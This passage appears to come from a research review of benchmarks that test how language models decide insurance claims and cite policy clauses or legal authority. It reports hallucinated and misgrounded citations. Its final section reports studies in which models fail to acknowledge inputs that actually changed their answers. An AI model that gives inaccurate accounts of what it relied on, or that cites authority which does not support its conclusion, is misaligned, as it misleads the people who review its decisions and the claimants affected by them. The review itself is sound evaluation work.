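| Qwen3-235B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
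| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant clauses may explain why GPT-5.1's high recall did not lead to higher accuracy. The other models' scores offer little support for this. Qwen3-235B has the second-lowest F1 but the second-highest accuracy, and the two least accurate models have almost the same precision as DeepSeek-R1. The scores are also separate averages, so they don't show how many correct decisions came with incomplete citations. Counting those would require a four-cell table like the one Liao used for the bar examination.

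About two-thirds of the claims call for a denial, so a program that denied every claim would score 0.66. Liu and colleagues also gave the three most accurate models the customer's story without the policy. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B scored 0.62 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.63, all slightly worse than denying every claim. With the policy, their scores were 15 to 20 percentage points higher. This is evidence that the decisions depended on the policy as a whole, and that the models could not work out the answers from the stories alone. It doesn't show that a decision depended on any particular clause the model cited. Testing that would require editing the clause.

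### Unmet conditions, exclusions and exceptions

The four combinations of D and R produce claims of very different difficulty:

| Type of claim | Correct decision | Number | Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, GPT-5.1 | Recall, DeepSeek-R1 | Recall, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, no exclusion applies | Pay | 881 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A condition unmet, no exclusion applies | Deny | 682 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
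| Conditions met, an exclusion applies | Deny | 556 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| A condition unmet, an exclusion applies | Deny | 502 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Both models leaned towards paying, so wrongful denials like the one in the leak example were less common than wrongful payments. Weighted by the number of claims, these scores mean that GPT-5.1 was wrong on about 30% of the claims the insurer should deny and 7% of those it should pay. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 21% and 12%.

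Models struggled most when a claim didn't meet a policy's conditions. One policy recognizes permanent and total blindness in both eyes only if corrected eyesight is below 0.02 or the field of vision has a radius under 5 degrees. The claimant's figures were 0.03 and 10 degrees. GLM-4.6 still approved the claim because the man needed full-time care, which it treated as meeting another item in the policy's definition of total disability.

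When a claim failed on two grounds, either of which would justify a denial, accuracy went up but the explanations got worse. GPT-5.1 correctly denied 64% of claims with only an unmet condition and 78% of claims that also triggered an exclusion, while its explanation coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.71. DeepSeek-R1's coverage fell from 0.73 to 0.57.

DeepSeek-R1 denied 71% of the claims with only an unmet condition, 82% of those with only an exclusion, and 85% of those with both. If it had spotted each ground independently at the first two rates, it would have denied about 95% of the claims with both (1 − 0.29 × 0.18). Perhaps a model that misses one problem in a story is also more likely to miss the other.

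A denial that cites only one of two grounds can be correct and still cause trouble for the policyholder, who may spend months disproving that ground only to learn that the claim fails on the other.

Every model was less accurate on the 573 claims that involved an exception to an exclusion. Accuracy was between 12% and 19% lower than on the rest, and DeepSeek-R1's drop was 15.62%. Explanation coverage fell less, by 5% to 9%. The models may often have mentioned the right facts but combined them wrongly, for example by noting that the leak was hidden and then applying the 14-day exclusion anyway. But the reference answers for claims with exceptions are also longer, with 5.31 points of explanation on average against 4.01 for the others. Accuracy generally fell as the number of points rose, so some of the loss may come from length alone.

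### What counts as a citation error

GPT-5.1's precision of 0.40 probably makes its citations look worse than they were. Liu and colleagues leave an exclusion off the reference list when the facts do not trigger it, reasoning that standard practice doesn't require an adjuster to cite it. However, they prompted the models to quote all directly relevant clauses, including exclusions. A model that quoted the pregnancy exclusion to say it did not apply would have lost precision, even though it followed a reasonable reading of the instruction and did what a careful adjuster might do.

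The scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't measure what an answer says about each clause. GPT-5.1's precision was about 0.34 on claims where no exclusion applied and about 0.50 on claims where one did.

An exclusion does belong on the list if its condition holds and an exception lifts it, as with E1 in the leak example. In one such claim, a man falls at home, spends five days in the hospital with a concussion and has laser surgery there to correct his vision. The reference list includes an exclusion for cosmetic surgery that an exception lifts, but also the policy's definition of "vaccine", which has no apparent connection to the claim. A model that sensibly leaves out the definition loses recall.

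An answer can also score low on recall even though it cites enough to justify its decision. In another case, a woman claimed outpatient costs after surgery for an ectopic pregnancy. DeepSeek-R1 denied the claim and cited only the policy's pregnancy exclusion, which names ectopic pregnancy. The reference list has eight entries, including the definitions of "hospital" and "accidental injury", so the answer's recall was 1/8. The exclusion alone justifies the denial, and nobody would need the definition of "accidental injury". The answer did omit a second ground for denial, because the outpatient visit took place ten days after discharge and the policy pays only for visits within seven days. California requires insurers to list every basis for a denial, so an insurer there would have to mention that ground.

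Liu and colleagues' scoring may also be too generous. Their instructions for matching clauses accept fragments and describe the core of an exclusion clause as its exclusion condition. Many policies put any exception to the exclusion in the same clause, after "unless" or "except". An answer that quoted such a clause without its exception could apparently receive full credit for the citation.

Three of the tested models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, also graded the answers by majority vote. They have the three highest scores for recall and for explanation coverage, which could reflect ability, longer answers, or a preference for wording like their own. The vote limits self-preference because no model could pass its own answer alone, and on 200 items the grades correlated with those of three experts at 0.86. Self-preference would also not explain why GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B have the lowest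 precision. Grades from a panel of outside models would show whether it affected the scores.

Some of the verdicts are open to more serious doubt. The exclusion in the car crash case removes benefits if the death "is caused by" conduct such as driving without a valid vehicle license. The reference answer establishes that the license had expired but doesn't address whether this caused the driver to swerve around a pedestrian.

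The same gap affects an example in which, according to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 failed by overlooking an active exclusion. A woman with early-stage cervical cancer tested positive for HIV, and her policy excludes cancers "due to" HIV infection. But the model quoted the exclusion, noted that it concerns disease caused by HIV, and concluded that it did not apply. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on medical evidence and on how a court would read the clause. Either way, the disagreement is about what the clause means, and a reviewer would handle it differently from a missed exclusion.

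### Rule judgments in InsClaimBench

*InsClaimBench*, from October 2026, makes causation a separate question. In its worked example, an exclusion blocks payment only if X is true:

X = e ∧ k ∧ v ∧ ¬z

Here *e* means that the excluded circumstance is present, *k* that it has the required connection to the loss, *v* that the exclusion is valid in law and under the contract, and *z* that an exception restores cover. In the leak, *e*, *k* and *v* are true because long seepage occurred, it caused the damage, and nobody disputes that E1 is valid. But *z* is also true because of X1, so X is false and E1 does not block the claim. In the car crash, the dispute would be about *k*.

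The benchmark contains 3,780 synthetic claims for motor, property and health insurance. Each claim comes with a set of rules that are true or false on its facts, for a total of 86,656 judgments. Experts' formulas combine the rules into three larger judgments, called modules: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether coverage conditions and exclusions permit payment. The insurer pays if all three are true, and another formula gives the amount. In one medical example, removing uncovered costs and other compensation reduces a bill of 24,000 yuan to 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 yuan and all of the rest, for a total of 7,000 yuan.

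InsClaimBench does not score citations. For each rule, the researchers gave a model the claim file and the rule's text and asked for a judgment. They then asked for the three module judgments and the decision to pay in separate requests, which included the claim file but neither the rule texts nor the model's earlier answers. Because the model never had to use its rule judgments to make the decision, a wrong rule judgment alongside a right decision does not prove that it reached the decision by bad reasoning.

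GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.48% of rules correctly, more than any other model, but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Most of that drop is arithmetic. There are about 23 rules per claim (86,656 ÷ 3,780), and if errors fell independently, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9548 to the power of 22.9, or about 35%. The same calculation for the other models gives a different picture:

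| Model | Rules right | Every rule right in a claim | Every rule right, if errors were independent | Decision right | Decision right with a rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% | 80.05% | 48.20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% | 79.29% | 51.03% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 14% | 76.64% | 54.15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 13% | 74.23% | 61.85% |
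| Kimi K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% | 80.19% | 67.49% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% | 77.46% | 54.63% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the most rule errors, but they were concentrated in fewer claims, and it got over a quarter of claims entirely right. Models repeatedly got some rules wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's most frequent error was on a property rule about whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion. It got this rule wrong in 44% of the relevant claims, and about as often in claims where it made a rule error but still decided correctly. An error rate that high could mean that the model interprets exclusions badly, or that it and the experts interpret this one differently.

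Across the six models, between 48% and 67% of claims combined a right decision with at least one wrong rule. The published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fill all four cells:

| | Every rule right | At least one rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision right** | 31.85% | 48.20% |
| **Decision wrong** | 5.05% | 14.90% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's decision was right 86% of the time when it had every rule right and 76% of the time when it had at least one wrong. The difference is small partly because many rules don't affect a particular claim. If a policy had lapsed, for instance, a mistake about the cause of the damage would not change the denial. The separate requests are probably another reason. The 5% of claims where the model had every rule right but the decision wrong are more troubling, because it evidently could judge each rule when asked about it.

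Getting the amount right was even harder. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest for getting both the decision and the amount right, at 73.15%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored lowest, at 47.54%.

### The comparison with experts

The four claims experts who checked a sample of InsClaimBench got every rule right in 92.46% of claims, far more than any model, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.90%. But they judged 93.99% of individual rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 24% of claims would be free of mistakes.

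Both of the experts' figures can hold only if they got roughly 80% of the rules wrong in the 7.54% of claims where they made any errors. That is hard to believe of people who made no mistakes in the other claims, though experts might occasionally misread a whole file. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the contrast between 92% and 37% is weak evidence that experts are more consistent than models.

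The experts' decisions provide a better comparison. They were right on 96.79% of claims, while no model scored much above 80%. The widest gap was in judging what happened and why, where the experts scored 97.61% and the models between 70% and 76%. But the experts had the rule texts throughout and the models decided without them, which could explain some of the gap.

### When the facts change

InsClaimBench also contains 3,405 pairs of claims that differ in selected facts. For instance, if the homeowner in the leak case notices a stain in the second week, the rule about unknown leaks should switch from true to false, the judgment on exclusions should change accordingly, and the payment should fall to zero.

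The models updated their judgments of single rules better than their judgments of modules. Among those that changed, GPT-5.6 Sol judged both versions correctly for 84.22% of rules but only 67.71% of modules. When its first judgment of a module was correct but the new facts should have reversed it, the model got the new version wrong 29.55% of the time. That failure rate ranged from 28.57% to 39.98% across the six models.

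Of the six models, Qwen3.5-27B was the most likely to keep its module judgments when nothing should have changed (93.83% of cases), but the least likely to change them when it should have (51.83%).

The researchers describe these failures as updates getting lost between the rules and the larger judgments. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that the rule requests included the exact text to apply and the module requests did not. Giving the models the rule texts at every stage would show how much of the problem remains.

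Even when a model judged every changed rule correctly and got the first amount right, it got the edited claim's amount wrong in 8.69% to 18.89% of pairs. In some pairs, a module changed but the correct payment stayed the same, as it would if the claim already failed for another reason. When models got both amounts right in these pairs, they still misjudged a changed module 27% to 68% of the time. Each model had only 111 to 147 such pairs, so this second range is rough.

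GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the claim files, which might have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a second set and compared the accuracy of decisions on the two sets. No model's accuracy for any type of insurance changed by more than 1.09 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is reassuring about the decisions, but the researchers did not report the same check for single rules, where GPT-5.6 Sol had its clearest lead.

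### A broker's test with near-perfect scores

Coverage Cat's *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (November 2026) reports much more favorable results. Coverage Cat, which calls itself an "AI-native insurance broker" on Product Hunt's *Coverage Cat* page, tested 12 models on 240 fictional tasks. Some tasks involved reading policy documents or identifying missing facts. In the 48 workflow tasks, a model had to gather the necessary information about a customer, compare offers, choose one the customer qualified for, and submit the application only with consent.

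To pass, a model had to fill in the answer's fields correctly, use the right format, take the right actions and quote the applicable sources exactly, apart from spacing. A model that chose the right offer but misquoted the rule behind it failed. Unlike the averages in InsLogicBench, this score counts answers that get both the decision and the source right, though it does not check every sentence.

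Five models passed all 48 workflow tasks: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each failed one. The lowest scores were from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed 33, and Kimi K3, which passed 25.

The document questions are more relevant to citations, but Coverage Cat charts each model's score only for the workflow, so the average for the document questions has to be calculated from its other figures. The nine models in the original run passed 375 of 432 workflow attempts (86.8%). This was 8.10 percentage points below their result on the basic document questions, so they passed about 94.9% of those. They passed about 94.0% of the versions with changed dates, a drop of 0.93 points that is small enough to be chance.

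Most of the workflow failures had little to do with reading policies. Each of the nine models had correct field values in at least 47 of 48 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no quotation errors, but it put its answer in an invalid format 15 times, which accounts for all its failures. When Coverage Cat specified the format more precisely and ran the tasks twice, Sonnet passed 95 of 96 attempts, up from 64. Kimi K3 had 12 quotation errors, and GLM 5.3 had 6. A single changed word could cause a quotation error, so a misquotation doesn't necessarily mean the model chose the wrong passage. Coverage Cat recorded only five attempts with the wrong source or purpose, all by DeepSeek V3.2, and one with a missing citation.

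The evidence behind these results is limited. Coverage Cat sells insurance with the help of AI, so it has an interest in the outcome. AI wrote the tasks and answer keys, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them. The 240 tasks come from eight rule templates, so a model that handles those eight patterns can pass every task. Coverage Cat warns that a perfect score means it observed no failures and does not guarantee future success.

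### Why the results differ

Newer models are an obvious explanation for the difference in scores. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Coverage Cat set reasoning effort to high for all but one of its models. InsClaimBench included GPT-5.6 Sol, but several of its other models were smaller or cheaper versions. No two of the three studies tested the same model, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the difference comes from progress in the models.

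Coverage Cat's tasks also seem easier. DeepSeek V3.2, from an older generation than the DeepSeek model in InsClaimBench, got the field values right in 47 of 48 workflow tasks, so we can learn little about the newest models' limits from their success on these tasks. Eight templates also cannot contain much of the variety in 110 real policies, or in claims with about 23 rules each.

The tasks also differ. A broker's assistant checks whether a customer meets an offer's requirements, while an adjuster decides whether an exclusion defeats cover and whether an exception restores it. Accuracy in InsLogicBench fell by 12% to 19% on claims that required the adjuster's decisions. Coverage Cat included eight traps, such as a cheaper offer whose requirements the household did not meet, and six of the nine original models passed at least seven. Rejecting an unsuitable offer can take a single comparison,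 whereas deciding the six-week leak claim requires applying three clauses in the right order.

Finally, the scoring rules treat similar answers differently. InsLogicBench marks an answer down for quoting an exclusion that does not apply and for leaving out a definition that happens to be on the list, so even a perfect adjuster might not reach an F1 of 1. Coverage Cat fails an otherwise correct answer for one altered word in a quotation. GPT-5.1's citation score of 0.54 and GPT-6 Astra's workflow score of 100% therefore cannot be compared directly. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 573 InsLogicBench claims with exceptions would be a fairer test of whether the newest models can handle such claims.

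## Legal questions answered correctly with the wrong authority

The insurance benchmarks do not report how often a model reaches the right decision but cites the wrong clause. InsLogicBench reported separate averages for decisions and citations, and InsClaimBench did not score citations. Legal researchers have come closer to measuring this, though several of them made models recall the law from memory, which a model does not have to do when the policy is in the prompt.

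### The bar examination

Liao gave four models 118 civil-law and 120 criminal-law questions from Taiwan's bar examinations of 2022 and 2025. Each question had four options, and each model answered it five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention citations, but the models cited articles of the codes anyway, as published solutions to the exam usually do. In criminal law, their answers divided as follows (in percent):

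| Model | Right, cites the governing provision | Right, misses it | Wrong, cites it | Wrong, misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

Depending on the model, 24.0% to 42.4% of answers were correct but did not cite the governing provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% cited it but were wrong.

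In the same figures, answers with a correct citation were hardly more likely to be right. Gemma cited the governing provision in 34% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. The shares were 40% and 40% for LLaMA, 39% and 36% for GPT-4o-mini, and 65% and 67% for Qwen. A reader who confirmed that the citation was the governing provision would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right.

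In civil law, 32.7% to 63.1% of answers were correct but did not cite the governing provision. Three of the models cited it in at most 11% of all their answers, while Qwen cited it in about half.

When the models answered correctly without citing the right provision, they usually cited a wrong one rather than nothing. Of GPT-4o-mini's criminal-law answers, 24.5% were correct but cited only wrong provisions, and another 2.5% were correct but cited nothing. Gemma left out citations more often (15.3%), but wrong citations were still more common (27.1%).

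Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. If each model either knew the answer or picked one of the four options at random, GPT-4o-mini's score of 44.5% on the criminal-law questions would mean that it knew 26% of the answers and guessed another 18.5% correctly. Luck could then account for up to two-thirds of the right answers it gave without the governing provision, but less than a third of Gemma's, because Gemma was right more often and had fewer questions left to guess.

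A model may also have learned a rule without its number. When Gemma answered civil-law questions correctly but didn't cite the governing article, 42% of the articles it cited were numbered within 50 of the correct one. Codes group related rules together, so a nearby citation could be the wrong number for the right rule or a neighboring rule that doesn't apply. On one inheritance-law question (number 42 of the 2022 civil paper), Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited Article 1146, which governs it. It cited three other articles in each run, and most pairs of runs had no cited article in common. If those articles had produced the answer, we would expect them to vary less between runs.

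Liao also removed the answer options and asked the models to name up to three governing articles. On civil-law questions, Qwen named the right article 42.4% of the time, and the other models did so between 5% and 7% of the time. Qwen's correct exam answers failed to cite the governing article 23.3% of the time when Qwen could name it in this separate test, and 64.1% of the time when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini expressed uncertainty about the wording of every civil-law article it was asked to recite, yet it cited articles in 89.7% of its civil-law exam answers.

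### Permission to leave the number out

In another version of the civil-law test, Liao added one sentence to the prompt telling the models they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number.

| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Answers citing an article, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 42.5% | 42.5% | 79.5% | 5.1% |
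| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 72.4% | 96.4% | 57.3% |

For three of the models, citations fell to about 5% of answers and accuracy barely changed. These models evidently did not need to write an article number to choose the right option. They may still have used the rule in that article, and Liao makes no claim about how they reached their answers. The test also doesn't show that the dropped citations were wrong.

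Of these three models' answers that gave no article number, 85.7% still appealed to the law in general terms, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". Dropping the clause number from a denial letter in the same way would not help a homeowner, because "under the terms of your policy" gives no clause to look up.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described situations from 1,000 American judicial opinions and asked 21 models to name, from memory, the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the poor answers still named a specific authority. When the researchers told three models not to guess, that share fell from 100% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. The number of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

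Those scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The answer key was the list of authorities in the court's opinion, often a dozen or more, so citing a relevant case that the court had not mentioned counted as an error. The models did better at checking a citation that was already in the question, scoring between 41 and 96. But the marking scheme gives two points out of five for some wrong answers, so a score near 40 may still mean failure.

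Strict matching also affects Liao's results. Each question had one governing provision, taken from commercial solution manuals and checked against the official database, and citing a reasonable alternative counted as a miss. None of the four models was a frontier reasoning model, so today's strongest systems may well make fewer of these errors.

### Supplying the statute

Xu, Huo and colleagues (*GRACE*, 2026) tested how much changes when the model can read the law by running 195 test questions both open-book and closed-book. The full dataset has 1,915 questions on Canadian federal statutes. In one question, a foreign embassy buys a house in Ottawa for its diplomats. Section 4(1) of the relevant act prohibits non-Canadians from buying residential property, but section 4(4) lets foreign states buy it for diplomatic purposes. A full answer needs both the prohibition and the exception, as with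 E1 and X1 in the leak policy.

The researchers compared Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with CLeAR-4B, a version they had trained on GRACE. Recall and precision here measure how well the sections a model cited match those in the reference answer.

| Model | Statute supplied | Section recall | Section precision | Quotations | Untraceable quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57.9% | 88.9% | 57 | 21.1% |
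| Qwen3-4B | No | 9.8% | 74.3% | 184 | 96.7% |
| CLeAR-4B | Yes | 78.1% | 85.1% | 344 | 19.5% |
| CLeAR-4B | No | 16.5% | 44.6% | 273 | 83.2% |

Supplying the statute raised recall nearly sixfold for Qwen3-4B and nearly fivefold for CLeAR-4B, and reduced untraceable quotations from most of the total to about a fifth. Even with the statute, Qwen3-4B missed 42% of the reference sections and CLeAR-4B missed 22%.

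Training helped mainly when the statute was available. Without the statute, CLeAR-4B wrote about 227 quotations that the researchers could not trace to it, compared with about 178 from the untrained model. CLeAR-4B's answers without the statute were also more fluent, which makes these quotations harder to spot.

Qwen3-4B's closed-book precision of 74.3% seems too high for a model that found under a tenth of the reference sections. It probably cited very few sections. Some questions also mention a section, such as 4(1) in the embassy question, so the model could score by repeating it.

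Both models have about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models an insurer would probably use, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The reference sections come from a larger model's answers, and the expert review Xu and colleagues planned was not finished in time. CLeAR-4B learned from the same larger model, which probably raised its agreement with those sections. GRACE measures how closely an answer's wording resembles the reference, not whether its conclusion is right, so it can't be used to measure how often a right answer cited the wrong section.

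### Long research reports

A report that cites 20 authorities can misuse them in more ways than an exam answer can. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, had seven systems write reports on 72 questions of Chinese law and checked each citation at three levels:

- Existence: can the checker find the cited law or case?
- Fidelity: does the report describe it accurately, including its conditions and exceptions?
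- Applicability: does it back the particular claim that cites it?

A citation is scored from 0 to 1 on each of the three levels, and the three scores are multiplied to give its overall score. A real statute (1) that is described without a key condition (0.5) and cited for a claim it only partly supports (0.5) scores 0.25. Fidelity and applicability together are close to what we have called support. A report's trust score is the average of its citation scores, and a separate coverage score measures how much of the requested discussion the report contains.

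| System | Coverage | Trust | Law citations | Case citations | Existence score per law citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 0.40 | 0.91 | 360 | 0 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 175 | 1 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | 0.94 | 0.81 | 603 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Deli DR | 0.92 | 0.81 | 797 | 22 | 0.93 |
| Deli LegalAI | 0.87 | 0.80 | 564 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.92 | 0.77 | 837 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Qwen DR | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1,223 | 158 | 0.92 |

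Systems that cited more tended to have lower trust scores. GPT-5 cited between two and three authorities per report, and Qwen DR, a research agent that searches in several steps, cited about 19. But the trust score is a poor way to rank systems. Farui, a legal product, came first even though its law citations had by far the lowest existence score. The trust score is an average across reports, and a report with no citations gets full marks, so a system can do well if its bad citations are concentrated in a few reports.

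Search tools did not solve the problem. When Qwen3.6 Plus could search both laws and cases, its case citations rose from 4 to 146 and its trust score fell from 0.77 to 0.74. The checker could not match about a fifth of those 146 citations to a real case, though some of the unmatched cases may exist outside the databases it used.

The researchers then had a model revise those reports. The trust score rose to 0.81 when they told the model only which citations did not exist, and to 0.89 when they told it about all three kinds of error. After the first kind of revision, nearly every remaining case was real, but much of the misuse remained, with the cases averaging only 0.78 for fidelity and 0.76 for applicability.

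One of Qwen DR's reports contains an example of that misuse. It cites a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement, in which one party argued that a clause on land-use rights was a gift contract. The court rejected the argument, holding that the clause could not be separated from the rest of the agreement, but the report states that the court treated the clause as a gift contract. Someone who checked only that the case existed and concerned a disputed gift would have accepted the citation.

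Another Qwen DR report claims that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not apply to a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement. It cites Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which lets a donor revoke a gift before the transfer, with a few exceptions. None of those exceptions mentions divorce agreements, so the article on its own comes closer to supporting the opposite claim.

A legal expert who checked 837 of the automatic judgments agreed with about 90% of them. The trust score covers only the citations a report includes, and this gap matters for insurance. A report that described E1 accurately but never mentioned X1 could score full marks for that citation. Li and colleagues do not mark each report's conclusion as right or wrong, so their scores can't be divided into Liao's four groups.

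### Commercial research tools

Lawyers more often use products that search a legal database before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on about 200 questions. The products were Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded, meaning that its key statements cited law that supports them and applies to the question. An answer would be misgrounded, for example, if it correctly stated that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

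Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cited authority that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third. Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI did so for about 20%, because it often refused to answer or cited nothing. The hallucination rate combines wrong answers with right answers that cite the wrong authority, so we can't tell from it how common the second kind was.

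Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool said a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, when the court had only been describing an announcement by the defendant. This mistake is similar to the one in the Chinese gift case, and readers would have to read the judgment to notice either.

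These figures are now out of date. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four beat the lawyers but struggled with questions about specific citations or several jurisdictions. In a press release, Alexi put its accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%. Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were absent, so the results do not update Magesh and colleagues' figures for Westlaw and Lexis.

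*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing laws across all 50 states. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions were about unemployment insurance, and the answer key came from a survey by Department of Labor attorneys. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's tool erred in the opposite direction, finding only 29% of the laws.

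One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for Alaska, citing provisions on food-stamp recovery and child support. These provisions are on the right topic, but none of them grants that power.

The answer key also had errors. Afane and colleagues checked it against the answers of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and found 135 laws that the attorneys had missed. The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. On the three questions where they did check, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right. At that rate, a full correction would add at most about 4 percentage points to Westlaw's accuracy. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had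 to cut background that the other tools received.

The evidence from legal practice is worrying, but it doesn't give an error rate. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reports that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total depends on how often the tools are wrong, but also on how many people use AI and how often courts notice the errors.

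*Commit or Abstain?* also reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. Someone would need to repeat Magesh and colleagues' audit to get current, separate rates of correctness and grounding for the main Westlaw and Lexis research assistants.

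### With the policy in the prompt

Memory errors should mostly disappear when the model can read the policy, because the clause numbers are in the text. The closed-book results from Taiwan, *LegalCiteBench* and GRACE therefore overstate how often such a system would cite the wrong clause. Confusion over which court has overruled which will also matter less, unless the claim depends on case law, as a dispute over the first 13 days of a leak might.

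Models can also answer insurance questions correctly by luck, and are more likely to do so than on the bar examination. A random guess between "covered" and "not covered" is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on the bar examination. A correct coverage decision is therefore even weaker evidence that the model found the governing clauses.

Models can also omit or misuse clauses in insurance answers. The models in GRACE missed sections of statutes they had been given, and no model in InsLogicBench found more than 84% of the governing clauses, although each had the complete policy. The error in the gift case could easily occur in insurance, because a claim file contains arguments as well as facts. The homeowner may insist in a letter that the leak was hidden, and the insurer's plumber may say it was not. A model could cite either document as though it settled whether X1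 applies.

The sentence Liao added to the prompt would be little use in a denial letter, since California and the federal rules for benefit plans require the letter to refer to the provision. Liao's experiment also shows only what happens when the citation is removed and the law stays the same. If the prompt includes the policy, a tester can change the clause itself and see whether the verdict changes to match.

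## Experiments that change the authority or the source text

To find out whether a model used the clauses it cites, a tester has to edit the policy and compare the answers, because the text of an answer doesn't show this. Models are poor at reporting what they relied on, so asking them is not a good substitute, though it would be much quicker.

### Asking the model what it used

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents per question and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision the most. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time. On 200 questions, the model picked the right document only 26% of the time.

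Newer models similarly often fail to credit what influenced their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models what they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but in no more than one of four attempts without it. Nine of the models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the influential cases. GPT-5.5 credited it in 55% of them, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

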